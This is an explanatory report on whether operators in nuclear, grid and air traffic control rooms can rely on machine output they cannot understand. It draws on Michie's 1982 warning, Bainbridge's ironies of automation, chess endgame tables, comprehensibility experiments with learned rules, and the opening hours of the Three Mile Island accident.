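# Can control-room operators rely on machine output they do not understand? From Donald Michie's 1982 warning to the present

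## What control-room operators need to understand

A control room is where a small crew of operators supervises a large technical process and steps in when something goes wrong. Nuclear power stations, electricity grids, chemical works and air traffic control centres have them, and an airliner's cockpit serves much the same purpose. Automatic systems do most of the minute-to-minute work. They hold temperatures and flows at set values, raise alarms and, increasingly, diagnose faults and recommend remedies. The operators are still responsible for the result.

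In 1982 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, warned against filling the control rooms of nuclear power stations and air traffic control centres with machine output that nobody there understands. In this report, "opaque" output is an alarm, diagnosis, recommendation or automatic action whose grounds the operator cannot follow in the time available. Operators may still be able to rely on such output, since people rely all the time on things they cannot explain. "Understanding" a machine can also mean several things, some of which an operator can probably do without.

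### Supervising a process that runs itself

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses everyone who works the controls of a power reactor. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing* describes two grades: reactor operators, who handle the controls, and senior reactor operators, who supervise them. About 3,600 people hold active power-reactor licences, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing*. The rules on presence are so strict that the NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) reported a lapse of about 18 seconds. In September 1994, the supervisor responsible for the control room at the Hope Creek plant had walked into the office next door, leaving no licensed senior operator in the room. A grid control room can be much larger. The replica used for the experiment in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*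 has 16 consoles at three desks, facing a wall of 40 monitors.

Engineers call the work in these rooms supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the name to an analogy between an operator directing a computer and a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. Its simplest example is a lift operator who sees a latecomer and presses the button that reopens the doors. The supervisor repeatedly plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the episode. Sheridan's *Automation* puts diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis matters most for this report's question because it is when an operator decides whether to believe the machine. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy considered, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards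 when conditions became extreme. The crew took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening failures from start to finish.

To do any of this, an operator needs a mental model, an idea of how the plant and its automation behave that is good enough to predict what they will do next. The model may differ considerably from the actual plant, and operators often cannot put it into words. Their descriptions may even contradict what they do. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore suggest testing the model by asking the operator how likely each possible action is to produce each response, then comparing the answers with what happens. An operator whose confident predictions often fail needs better training or better information. US weather forecasters had by then been getting modest feedback of this kind for about 15 years.

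Control-room computers have since taken on more of the analysis. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) describes digital systems that monitor, diagnose and predict as well as control, and warns that operators may perform worse when these systems degrade. Grid software is also moving from indicating problems to proposing corrective actions, according to *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*. Human operators remain, however. Even for new reactors that should cope with accidents without human help, the NRC requires enough licensed operators to monitor a fuelled reactor continually.

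### Four things an operator may fail to understand

One thing operators need to understand is the state of the plant. Suppose a tank has a slow leak and an automatic controller that holds its water level. As water drains away, the controller opens the inlet valve wider and the level reading stays normal, so an operator who looks only at the level believes the tank is sound. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until the trend is beyond control.

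An operator who knows the plant well may still lose track of what the automation is doing. The National Academies describe older control rooms where mechanical counters showed the position of a device that an automatic system usually moved. The counters happened to click when the position changed, so operators could hear the automation working without looking at it, which a silent screen does not allow. Keeping track is harder when the automation has modes, which are settings that change how it responds to the same input. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a navigation device, which may plot quite different routes to the same address depending on whether it is set for driving or walking.

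Operators also need to understand why the machine gave a particular output. David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), borrows an example from chip design. A program lays out a circuit but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer can see what the program did, but not why it put the parts where it did or why it could not connect the last five wires, and so has to rethink the whole problem from the beginning.

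Finally, operators need to know how often such outputs are right, which people often misjudge by intuition. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of every 1,000, and an alarm sounds for 99% of faults and 1% of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks, it will sound 99 times for a real fault and 999 times when there is no fault. The alarm is right in 99% of checks, but when it sounds, there is only a 9% chance that a fault is present. O'Hara and colleagues therefore count missed faults and false alarms separately, and add that a system's reliability may differ between contexts of use.

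An operator can have one of these four kinds of knowledge without the others. An operator may know how reliable an alarm has been without knowing why it sounded this time. Another may understand every step behind a recommendation and still be wrong about the state of the plant, because the same faulty sensor feeds both the recommendation and the display. Opacity in Michie's sense mainly concerns the grounds for the output, so the question is largely whether the other three kinds of knowledge can substitute for knowing those grounds.

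Regulators have mostly asked for all of them. O'Hara and colleagues, who wrote design guidance for the NRC's safety reviewers, want displays to show the automation's goals, status, progress and reasoning. They also want operators to have "well-calibrated" trust, meaning that they know when the automation is reliable, when it needs closer watching and when it is unsuitable. The NRC licence examination covers the failure modes of control and safety systems, their automatic and manual features, and the reasons for operating limits. Operators learn this general knowledge of the design before the shift, and it helps with a particular output only if they can apply it in time.

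### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, presented *Ironies of Automation* at a conference in Baden-Baden in September 1982, the year of Michie's warning, and published a revised version in 1983. The five-page paper contains no experiment of its own. Bainbridge argues that designers regard operators as unreliable and so automate whatever a machine can do. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of jobs that the designers could not think how to automate, usually including the hardest one, taking over when the automatic system fails.

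Operators also lose practice when a controller runs the plant. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting with very few actions, and the output changes smoothly, whereas a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades with disuse, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automatic controller may be a novice again by the time it fails. Lack of skill is a particular problem then, because something is probably wrong with the process and it needs unusual handling.

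Operators' knowledge of the process also deteriorates without use, because people retrieve easily only what they use often, and this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Operators also need short-lived knowledge of the plant's current state. Those who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine has no time to do this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

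Current licensing rules partly meet this need. To stay active, a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. After a lapse, the NRC requires 40 hours under supervision before the operator may resume. Every operator also goes through a requalification programme of at most 24 months and takes an operating test every year. But a quiet shift spent watching automation counts towards the quarterly minimum as much as a difficult one. Operators therefore have to practise difficult situations in a simulator, which, as Bainbridge pointed out, cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of.

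The remaining task is monitoring. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. So the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator write a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This picture is perhaps a little too bleak about real operators. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* reports field studies at two plants with different control rooms, and operators at both had developed their own strategies to make monitoring easier.

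Bainbridge concluded that even an operator who stays alert "has been given an impossible task." The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, and makes them faster, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve these decisions if it was not good enough to make them.

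People can often recognise a bad answer without being able to produce a good one, so "impossible" is too strong as a general verdict. An operator who could never compute the best way to cool a reactor may still know that the recommended pump has been dismantled. But the argument does establish that operators need some separate knowledge of the problem, and that automation tends to remove the practice that would have given it to them.

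Bainbridge's remedy is similar to Michie's. If operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can follow, and work at a speed they can keep up with, even when this is technically less efficient. But some failures unfold within seconds, too fast for anyone to understand them, so demonstrated reliability has to replace understanding. For these failures, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the investment. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

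The experiments Bainbridge cited had mixed results. In one, operators performed worse with computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. In another, people did better by hand when controlling a single loop, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. So the size of the risk that the ironies describe varies with the task. The last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

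### Filtering a finished answer

Bainbridge wrote mainly about controllers, while Woods, then at the research laboratories of the reactor builder Westinghouse, wrote about programs that give advice. Woods imagined a "computer consultant" whose designers cared only that its solutions were usually correct. The user enters the data the machine requests, receives a solution, and accepts or overrides it. This leaves the user with two jobs, gathering data for the machine and filtering out its bad answers. The design gives hardly any support for the filtering, and Woods observed that very little was known about how well people do it.

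The user's formal authority may not help much either. An operator who overrides the machine and is wrong will have a lot to explain, while one who goes along with it has an excuse. Woods called this a double-bind of responsibility and authority, and expected users to escape it either by finding reasons to call the machine unreliable and always rejecting its output, or by never overriding it. Having users work out their own solution first and compare it with the machine's would duplicate the work and require the skill that people lose when a machine does the job for them. Woods also met commercial developers who were reluctant to provide explanations, because a series of them might help competitors build a comparable product.

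Woods preferred advice that leaves the user in charge of solving the problem, such as a warning that a plan lacks some prerequisite or a reminder of its side effects. An operator can weigh such advice as evidence, but can in practice only accept or reject a finished solution.

Operators sometimes accept a wrong output, which is over-reliance, and sometimes reject a right one, which is under-reliance. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Some intervene too often because they do not understand what the system will do if left alone. Sheridan and Hennessy also cite evidence that relative novices may hand a task to a computer even when readily available evidence shows that they would do it better and faster themselves. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to use an automatic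 cue instead of checking other evidence.

### When a checking operator makes things worse

The two errors pull against each other, and a small calculation shows how. The figures are invented. A machine gives a wrong output in 2% of cases. Its operator catches 60% of the wrong outputs and repairs them, but also rejects 2% of the right ones, and half of those rejections end in error. The total error rate is

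0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0178, or 1.78%.

Following the machine blindly would give 2%, so the operator helps slightly. If the same operator rejected 5% of the right outputs instead of 2%, the total would be 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0325, or 3.25%, and the plant would be safer with nobody checking. Woods had noted that a badly matched human and machine may do worse than the machine alone.

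More generally, the total error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*rh*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the operator catches, *r* is the share of its right outputs that the operator rejects, and *h* is the share of those rejections that end in error. Checking reduces total errors only while *r* stays below *ec* / ((1 − *e*)*h*). With the figures above, that limit is about 2.4%. If the machine improves tenfold, to one error in 500 cases, the limit falls to about 0.24%, or roughly one right output in 400. This is a numerical form of Bainbridge's irony, because right outputs so outnumber wrong ones that even rare mistaken rejections can cause more errors than the operator's checking prevents.

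More suspicious operators catch more wrong outputs but also reject more right ones. Woods distinguishes two quantities from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the response criterion is how much evidence a person needs before accepting or rejecting a solution. Researchers have measured both in nuclear operations, for instance in *Fault diagnosis with multi-state alarms in a nuclear power control simulator*. In the standard version of the theory, an operator who catches 60% of wrong outputs while rejecting 2% of right ones can catch 80% by becoming more suspicious, without any gain in sensitivity, but will then reject about 7% of the right ones.

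| Operator (illustrative figures) | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected | Errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the machine blindly | 0% | 0% | 200 |
| Checks, and seldom rejects a right output | 60% | 2% | 178 |
| Checks, and rejects right outputs more often | 60% | 5% | 325 |
| Is more suspicious but no better at telling right from wrong | 80% | 7% | 383 |
| Is better at telling right from wrong | 80% | 1% | 89 |

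The table treats all errors as equally bad, but in a control room they seldom are. Rejecting a sound recommendation may cause a needless shutdown, while accepting a wrong one may wreck the plant. If an accepted wrong output does ten times the harm of an error that follows a mistaken rejection, blind reliance causes 2,000 units of harm and the operator who rejects 5% of right outputs causes 1,045, so a checker is worth having even if they reject right outputs rather too readily. Where the harms are closer to equal, understanding improves safety in this example only when it helps the operator tell right outputs from wrong ones. A fluent explanation that makes every output more convincing, including the wrong ones, can make the operator feel better informed without making them better at catching errors.

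## Donald Michie's 1982 warning and the experiments that tested it

Donald Michie was a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park before he became an artificial intelligence researcher in Edinburgh. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1982), a technical paper about machines that learn games, he warned that it would be undesirable for control rooms to become "polluted with uncomprehended descriptions generated by their associated computing systems." Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, who knew Michie, quotes the sentence in *The Importance of Explainability* (2024) as typical of him.

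Michie was probably worried about learned rules in particular, and not only about crowded alarm panels. His word "descriptions" is an odd one for a control-room computer's output, but machine-learning researchers at the time used it for a rule that a program had worked out from examples. His paper's subtitle also mentions "rule-based learning".

Michie and Johnston (1984) gave a fuller version of the warning in *The Creative Computer*, a book for general readers. They argued that engineers had always designed technology to get the most out of the machinery, and must now design it so that people can follow what it does. Otherwise computer systems would become too complex to control, which would be frustrating in an office but could be disastrous in a power station or a military warning centre. Their general argument concerns the ratio of people's means of understanding their surroundings to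 the complexity of those surroundings. Technology increases both, but they thought complexity had overtaken understanding at some point in the previous decade. They gave no measurements of either.

Their evidence from real control rooms is anecdotal, and includes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and three false warnings of a Soviet missile attack. A less famous case from a steelworks fits their argument better. In 1975 the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens opened a highly automated rolling mill at IJmuiden, and output fell. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation found that the operators did not fully understand the control theory in the computers' programs, and had become so unsure of themselves that they sometimes left the control pulpits empty. They waited to intervene until something was plainly going wrong, which was late to act. The consultants wanted displays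 to help operators understand the automation's decisions as well as the state of the process.

The mill's designers had also enclosed the path of the steel strip, so the operators could no longer see the material they were rolling. They lost their view of the process and their understanding of why the computer acted as it did at the same time, so we cannot tell from the story which loss did more damage.

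### A chess table that gave no reasons

Michie preferred to study the problem in chess, where a researcher can know for certain whether a move is right. In 1977 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, came to a conference in Toronto with a program that played a single ending, King and Queen against King and Rook. With best play, the side with the Queen can win from all but a few starting positions, and a chess master expects to win against anybody.

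Thompson had no complete set of rules for playing this ending, so he had the computer work backwards to find what to do in each of about four million possible positions. A program of this kind starts with positions where the result is already settled, such as checkmate. It then finds every position from which the winning side can move straight into one of those, and records the move. Next it finds the positions where every move open to the losing side leads to a position already marked as lost, and records the move that holds out longest. It repeats these steps, going one move further back each time, until it can reach no new positions. This produces a list that gives a move for each position. Michie and Johnston compare this method to that of a schoolchild who finds square roots difficult, and so squares every number likely to come up and reads the list in reverse.

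Thompson invited two International Masters, the former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day, to take the Queen against his table. Neither could win, even after many attempts, although every position they faced was winning. Players learn never to separate the King and the Rook in this ending, because the Rook seems to need the King's protection. The table separated them repeatedly, wherever some narrow line of play would postpone defeat. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind these moves, but Thompson could only tell them that the moves were in the table.

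Strong players could learn to beat it, given time. *Browne v Belle*, a blog post by DavidMMIX with notes on the games, describes how the grandmaster Walter Browne played the same ending. Browne conceded a draw after 45 moves of the first game, because the rules allow only 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He won the second game, in 1978. So a person can get better at dealing with an opaque system without any explanation from it. But Browne had time to think between games, and he lost only half a point by failing in the first. An air traffic controller who sees flights diverted for no apparent reason has to respond at once.

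Thompson's table was also never wrong. If Berliner or Day had supervised it and could override any move that looked mad, they would have replaced perfect defensive moves with worse ones. By itself, then, the story is an argument against letting people override the machine.

Michie and Johnston draw the opposite lesson by imagining the table in a factory or an air defence centre. Two supervisors watch the system do the industrial equivalent of separating its King and Rook, and ask each other whether it has broken down. A perfect system and a broken one may look the same to them. The worry is fair because a table for a real process is only as good as the model used to compute it, and a model of a power station, unlike the rules of chess, leaves things out. The issue is still practical, since ACAS X, a recent family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, also takes its advice from computed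 tables.

Even in chess, people cannot find the errors in such a table by reading it. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report for the US Army, describe work on a larger ending with about a hundred million positions. The only way they knew to validate the table was to build another from scratch and compare the two. When they moved their software to a new computer, the old and new versions disagreed, and it took five months to find out why.

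### The human window

A table of answers needs a great deal of memory but almost no calculation. A program can instead store very little and search through possible moves, replies and further moves each time it has to decide. Thompson also built a chess program of this kind, Belle, which examined several million future positions before each move and could beat 499 out of 500 players.

An operator who wants the reasons for an answer can get only the entry itself from the table. The searching program can print every step of its calculation, but this may run to a million or a hundred million positions, too many for anyone to digest. Michie and Johnston therefore call the table too "shallow" and the search too "deep". The human window is the narrow band of programs between them whose demands on both memory and calculation are on a human scale. Whether a program falls within it does not depend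 on how well the program performs, so a weak program can be as incomprehensible as a strong one.

There was some reason to think the band was not empty. In *High-Road and Low-Road Programs*, Michie (1982) considered problems for which every short program is too slow and every fast program is too large, which rules out both a long search and a giant table. Yet human experts had been producing acceptable answers to many such problems, including transport scheduling and stock control, so their methods had to be within the limits of human memory and calculation.

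Michie and Johnston estimated human mental capacity in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They thought their estimates might be off by around 50%.

| Human capacity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Information passing through one input or output channel | 30 bits per second |
| Information a person can explicitly store by the age of 50 | about 10 billion bits |
| Mental discriminations during intellectual work | 18 per second |
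| Items held in short-term memory | 7 |
| Time to reach a "chunk" in long-term memory | 2 seconds |
| Recall of successive elements of a chunk | 3 per second |

By these figures, no one could practically read a long search. Someone who made only one mental discrimination per position would need more than 15 hours to read a search of a million positions, and about 64 days without sleep to read one of a hundred million.

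The estimates are less decisive for Thompson's table. Fewer than 30 bits are enough to identify one of four million positions and give its move, so the whole table comes to about 120 million bits, or roughly 1% of what Michie and Johnston thought a person could store. Memorizing it at 30 bits per second would take about 46 days. That would be an absurd plan of study, but by their estimates the table would fit in a human memory. The trillion-bit stores they expected to see in industry would be about a hundred times too big.

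Someone who had memorised the table would play the ending perfectly but still have no idea why any move was good. As Michie and Johnston also say, the table contains no goals, threats or plans, which are the terms in which chess players think. The human window therefore requires a program both to be small enough to follow and to use concepts its users already have. The estimates in the table above apply only to the first requirement, and the second seems to matter at least as much.

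For the same reason, Michie and Johnston doubted that designers could make an opaque program comprehensible by adding a friendly display. They compared this to handing out powerful telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, when the curve of the earth blocks the view. They thought the program had to solve the problem in human terms from the start. They even wanted factory robots to pass signals to one another in synthesised speech so that supervisors could overhear them, much as operators in older control rooms could hear the mechanical counters click.

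### Decisions an operator can refute

Michie and Johnston wanted the decisions of any socially responsible system to be "not only scrutable but refutable". Anyone can scrutinise Thompson's table line by line, but they will find no claim in it that they could check and show to be false.

Suppose a grid program recommends disconnecting a power line and gives overheating as the reason. The operator can check another temperature reading, or remember that a crew has just reported a faulty sensor there, and may then have grounds to reject the recommendation. If the program gives only the recommendation, the operator must either follow it or overrule it on a hunch. In the most extreme case that Michie and Johnston describe, a warning system reports twenty incoming missiles, and the officer in charge must be able to ask what evidence the report is based on.

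People accept some decisions from other people without explanation, as drivers do when they obey a police officer directing traffic. Michie and Johnston reply that it is not very hard to tell when a police officer is drunk or mad, whereas a malfunctioning computer may give no such signs. This is a good reply, but it leaves open another possible remedy, an independent monitor that reliably detects malfunctions. Such a monitor would give supervisors some of the assurance that drivers get from watching the officer, though it would not make the grounds for each decision any clearer.

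A stated reason also helps only if the program used it to reach its recommendation. A designer could attach a plausible sentence about overheating to a recommendation that the program had reached in a different way. The operator would then check the temperature, find it high, and feel reassured about a decision that had nothing to do with temperature. This is probably the best argument for Michie's insistence on changing the program itself, since a program that works by rules people can read can display the rule it used.

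### How much performance to give up

Many engineers would have objected that machines and brains have different strengths, so the best method for a machine will not be the best method for a person. A weather forecaster cannot solve partial differential equations in their head, but that is no reason to stop the computer from solving them. Michie and Johnston set out this objection themselves, and agree with it if machine efficiency is all that matters. But they think other things matter too, and that performance "must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency". They consider the sacrifice affordable because machines keep getting cheaper relative to people.

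Falling computer prices will soon make up for a comprehensible program that needs ten times the computing power to reach the same answer, but not for one that gives more wrong answers. The book mostly discusses the need for more computing power, whereas in a control room the worry is wrong answers.

Even a loss of accuracy can be worth accepting, as the invented figures from the earlier calculation show. There, an opaque machine was wrong in 2% of cases, and a checking operator brought total errors down to 1.78%. Suppose a comprehensible machine is wrong twice as often, in 4% of cases, but the operator can follow its grounds and so catches 80% of its errors, while rejecting only 1% of its right outputs. If half of those rejections again end in error, the total is

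0.04 × 0.2 + 0.96 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0128, or 1.28%.

The control room is safer with the less accurate machine as long as that machine's error rate stays below about 6.6%. This holds only if understanding the machine's output improves the operator's checking as much as assumed.

Opacity can also discourage people from using a good program. Michie and Johnston mention one that diagnosed acute abdominal pain and might have saved lives, but could not explain its diagnoses. Doctors kept using it only because their superiors pressed them to. Michie and Johnston don't report how often the program was right or how often doctors ignored it, so the example shows that users disliked the opacity, but not how much harm it did.

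Michie and Johnston asked for comprehensibility only when a task is so difficult that people and machines have to solve it together, or when lives or the economy depend on it. So even a fairly simple decision in a nuclear plant would have to fall within the human window, though a simple program may meet that requirement without much effort. For other tasks of "low-to-middling complexity", they say, people have long used opaque machines without harm. A manager whose scheduling program produces better schedules than a person could has little wish to look inside it.

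The manager in this example is content with a black box "so long as" it does what he wants, which assumes that he can tell whether it does. He would soon notice a bad schedule because workers would be idle and jobs would be late, but a bad recommendation about cooling a reactor may look fine until it is too late to correct it. How easily and how soon operators can judge the result is perhaps a better guide to where opacity is tolerable than the complexity of the task.

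### Readable rules from the same examples

Michie's students and colleagues tried to show that a learning program could produce rules inside the human window. They started with ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan. The user supplies cases, each described by the same set of attributes and labelled with the right answer, and ID3 turns them into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. For a chess ending, the cases are positions, and the answer might be whether White can win.

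The trees worked. Quinlan's learned programs ran five times more efficiently than the best that people had written, according to Shapiro's (1983) Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*. But such rules tended to be opaque to their users. ID3 chooses questions by how well they sort the examples, so their order need not make sense to a chess player.

Alen Shapiro, whose research Michie encouraged and whose studentship came from one of Michie's grants, tried a method he called structured induction, which divides the problem up first. An expert breaks the main question into smaller ones that players would recognise, such as whether Black's Rook can be captured safely, or whether a pawn can reach the far end of the board without help. The expert supplies examples for each small question, and ID3 learns a small tree from them. The answers become attributes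 in the tree one level up, and a short tree at the top answers the main question.

He tested it on two endings. One was King and Pawn against King, with Black to move, which the expert divided into five subproblems. The other was King and Pawn against King and Rook, with White to move and the pawn one step from becoming a Queen. This second ending needed nine trees on four levels and was hard enough to trouble players of international master standard. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish chess champion, supplied the examples for it. In 1983 Kopec and Michie also wrote a report for the European Community on the mismatch between machine representations and human concepts. The Chessprogramming wiki gives its subtitle as "dangers and remedies".

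The structured rules for the second ending classified every position correctly. Shapiro also had the computer learn 50 unstructured trees for the same ending, and these were completely correct too. The structured version was therefore readable without being less accurate, but it required more human work because an expert had to find a sensible way to divide the problem. Shapiro also cites Ryszard Michalski's work on soya bean diseases, in which learned rules were more accurate than rules researchers had obtained by interviewing experts, and plant specialists could still check the learned rules.

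Interviewing the experts was very slow. Shapiro considered one finished rule per working day adequate progress, and the largest systems built this way had not got far beyond 2,000 rules. One estimate put a grandmaster's store of chess patterns at about 50,000. A pattern is not quite the same as a rule, but at that pace it would take well over a century to write them all down. Much of the difficulty is that experts cannot say how they reach their decisions, although they can readily supply good examples. Sheridan and Hennessy found the same problem with operators' mental models. Michie was therefore asking machines to give an accurate account of the grounds for their decisions, which skilled people often cannot do.

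### Problems that may have no human solution

Structured induction needs an expert who already has useful concepts for the problem. Michie and Hayes-Michie then asked what happens when nobody has them. They called such problems ultra-complex domains, and their examples include industrial processes with many interacting variables, a description that roughly fits the workings of a power station.

They used chess again. John Roycroft, whom they describe as the world's foremost scholar of endgames, studied the ending of King and two Bishops against King and Knight, for which Thompson had computed a complete table. When they tested him, he had mastered only part of the ending. They then turned to an ending they thought even harder, King and two Bishops against King and Queen, and asked thirteen grandmasters to look at one of the longest winning sequences and divide it into phases. Three replied,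 and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly.

This is weak evidence about what people can learn, since ten of the grandmasters may simply have been busy. Roycroft's case is stronger evidence, because he had an infallible source of answers, as much expertise as anyone alive, and time to study, and he still fell short. Some correct strategies may have no summary that a person could use. If a plant relied on such a strategy, the people running it would have to choose between a comprehensible method that performs worse and an opaque one for which they had other evidence of safety.

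Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that the machine would find new concepts and teach them to people. They wanted every rule to be in a form that both computers and people could interpret. They thought it dangerous to automate tasks such as air traffic control and nuclear accident warning without such rules. Their report gives encouraging results for software that invents intermediate concepts, but it does not describe anyone learning to play the harder ending from those concepts.

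### Measuring whether people understand a learned rule

In 1988 Michie also proposed three standards for machine learning. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong standard, it must also express what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. To meet the ultra-strong standard, it must also teach its rule to a person, who must then perform better than they would after studying only the same data.

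Nearly thirty years later, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported that nobody had documented an attempt at the ultra-strong test. The obstacle was that researchers had no agreed way to measure whether a person had understood a rule. Muggleton and colleagues adapted a measure from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. They defined a program's comprehensibility to a given population as the average accuracy with which people from that population, after briefly studying the program, can use it to classify new cases without looking at it again.

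Their first experiment used family trees. Cognitive science students at Osnabrück saw a short logic program that defined a relation called only "p", and answered seven questions about who stood in that relation to whom. The relation was grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent or ancestor, and the researchers also asked the students to give each relation a sensible name. Some students saw the words "mother" and "father" in the rules, and others saw the labels "q1" and "q2". The analysis covered 78 students, all of whom had taken at least one course in the programming language.

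| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Average score out of 7 with the correct name | Average score out of 7 with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who could identify the relation also used the rules better. But asking students to think of a name for it before they answered questions did not generally raise their scores, so finding the name looks more like a sign of understanding than a cause of it. Students scored higher on average with familiar words on all four problems, but the difference was statistically significant only for the grandfather problem.

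Shorter rules did not reliably help. A definition of great-grandparent needs eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers, or three if it uses the idea of a parent. But the shorter version gave only a marginal advantage, and only to students who had meaningless labels and had not yet thought about a name. The ancestor relation takes very few lines to write, but its definition refers to itself, and students found it the hardest of the four. It also came last, when they may have been tired. Counting lines is evidently a poor way to find out whether a program lies inside the human window.

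The second experiment was the ultra-strong test. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent problem as chemistry. Their 43 participants, again students in Osnabrück, read a list of invented substances linked by two kinds of reaction, and ten test results showing which pairs gave off heat. The hidden rule was that a pair gave off heat if exactly two reactions in a row led from the first substance to the second. A learning program called Metagol had found this rule and expressed it in four lines.

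One group of 22 students first tried to find the rule themselves, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs, then 5.24 after seeing Metagol's rules. A separate group, which saw the rules without first trying to find them, scored 4.33. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not statistically significant, so most of the improvement probably came from the rules rather than practice with the questions.

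This result supports Michie's idea, because people who could not discover a pattern could use it once a machine had put it into words. The size of the gain is less certain. Five of the seven questions were true-or-false and the other two had four possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 3 points. An average of 1.76 suggests that many students chose "don't know", which scored nothing. The students who had the rules still got between a quarter and two-fifths of the questions wrong, even though they had a correct four-line program, a background in logic and no time pressure.

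Machine teaching can also do harm, so a designer cannot assume that an unhelpful explanation is harmless. In 2021, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues reported on experiments with simple games in which they tried to specify a "cognitive window" for learned rules. People who received rules outside this window did worse than people who had no help.

### From small puzzles to control rooms

Researchers can know every right answer in chess endings and family trees, which they cannot in a control room. This allowed Shapiro to establish that his readable rules had lost no accuracy, and it allows an experiment to show that an explanation has made people perform worse. In a power station, it may take a long investigation to decide whether an operator should have followed the machine in a single case.

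The positions and puzzles also did not change while people worked on them. The chemistry students answered their questions at their own pace in a session of about 20 minutes, but an operator may have to follow a recommendation while the readings that prompted it are changing. Operators do, however, spend years learning the concepts of their own plant, whereas the students first met theirs that day. Because familiar concepts seem to matter so much, the students' scores could underestimate what a trained crew would understand.

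The definition used by Muggleton and colleagues makes comprehensibility depend on the reader. A rule may be clear to the engineers who designed a system but obscure to the night shift that has to use it. A test of control-room software would therefore need to involve the operators who will use it and give them no more time than they will have on the job.

A test of Michie's standard, that people should be able to refute the machine, would also need some wrong rules. Muggleton and colleagues gave every participant correct rules and measured how well people could apply them. On that measure, someone who understood a faulty rule and applied it faithfully would get full marks for comprehension, even though following the rule might wreck a plant. An experimenter would have to mix sound recommendations with faulty ones, give participants some independent evidence about the case, and count how often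 they rejected each kind.

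## Three Mile Island: operators who misread the plant

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania cut back an emergency cooling system that had started automatically. They should have left it running, and about half of the reactor core melted. Michie and Johnston used the accident as evidence that control rooms were becoming too hard to understand. The operators misunderstood a great deal that morning, but the rule that had started the cooling system was simple and familiar.

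In this kind of reactor, pumps circulate water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid at around 600°F. In the steam generators, this water heats a separate supply of water, which boils and drives the turbine. A tall tank called the pressurizer is connected to the reactor's loop and holds water at the bottom and steam at the top. The steam cushions changes in pressure and keeps it steady. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve on top of the tank opens.

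### The first hours

At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, heat built up in the reactor's loop, and the relief valve opened as it should. The reactor shut down a few seconds later, but a core keeps producing heat by radioactive decay and still needs cooling. The valve should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape through it.

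Backup pumps for the steam generators had started, but closed valves were blocking their water. An operator discovered this after eight minutes and opened the valves. The delay probably did little damage by itself, though it took up the crew's attention.

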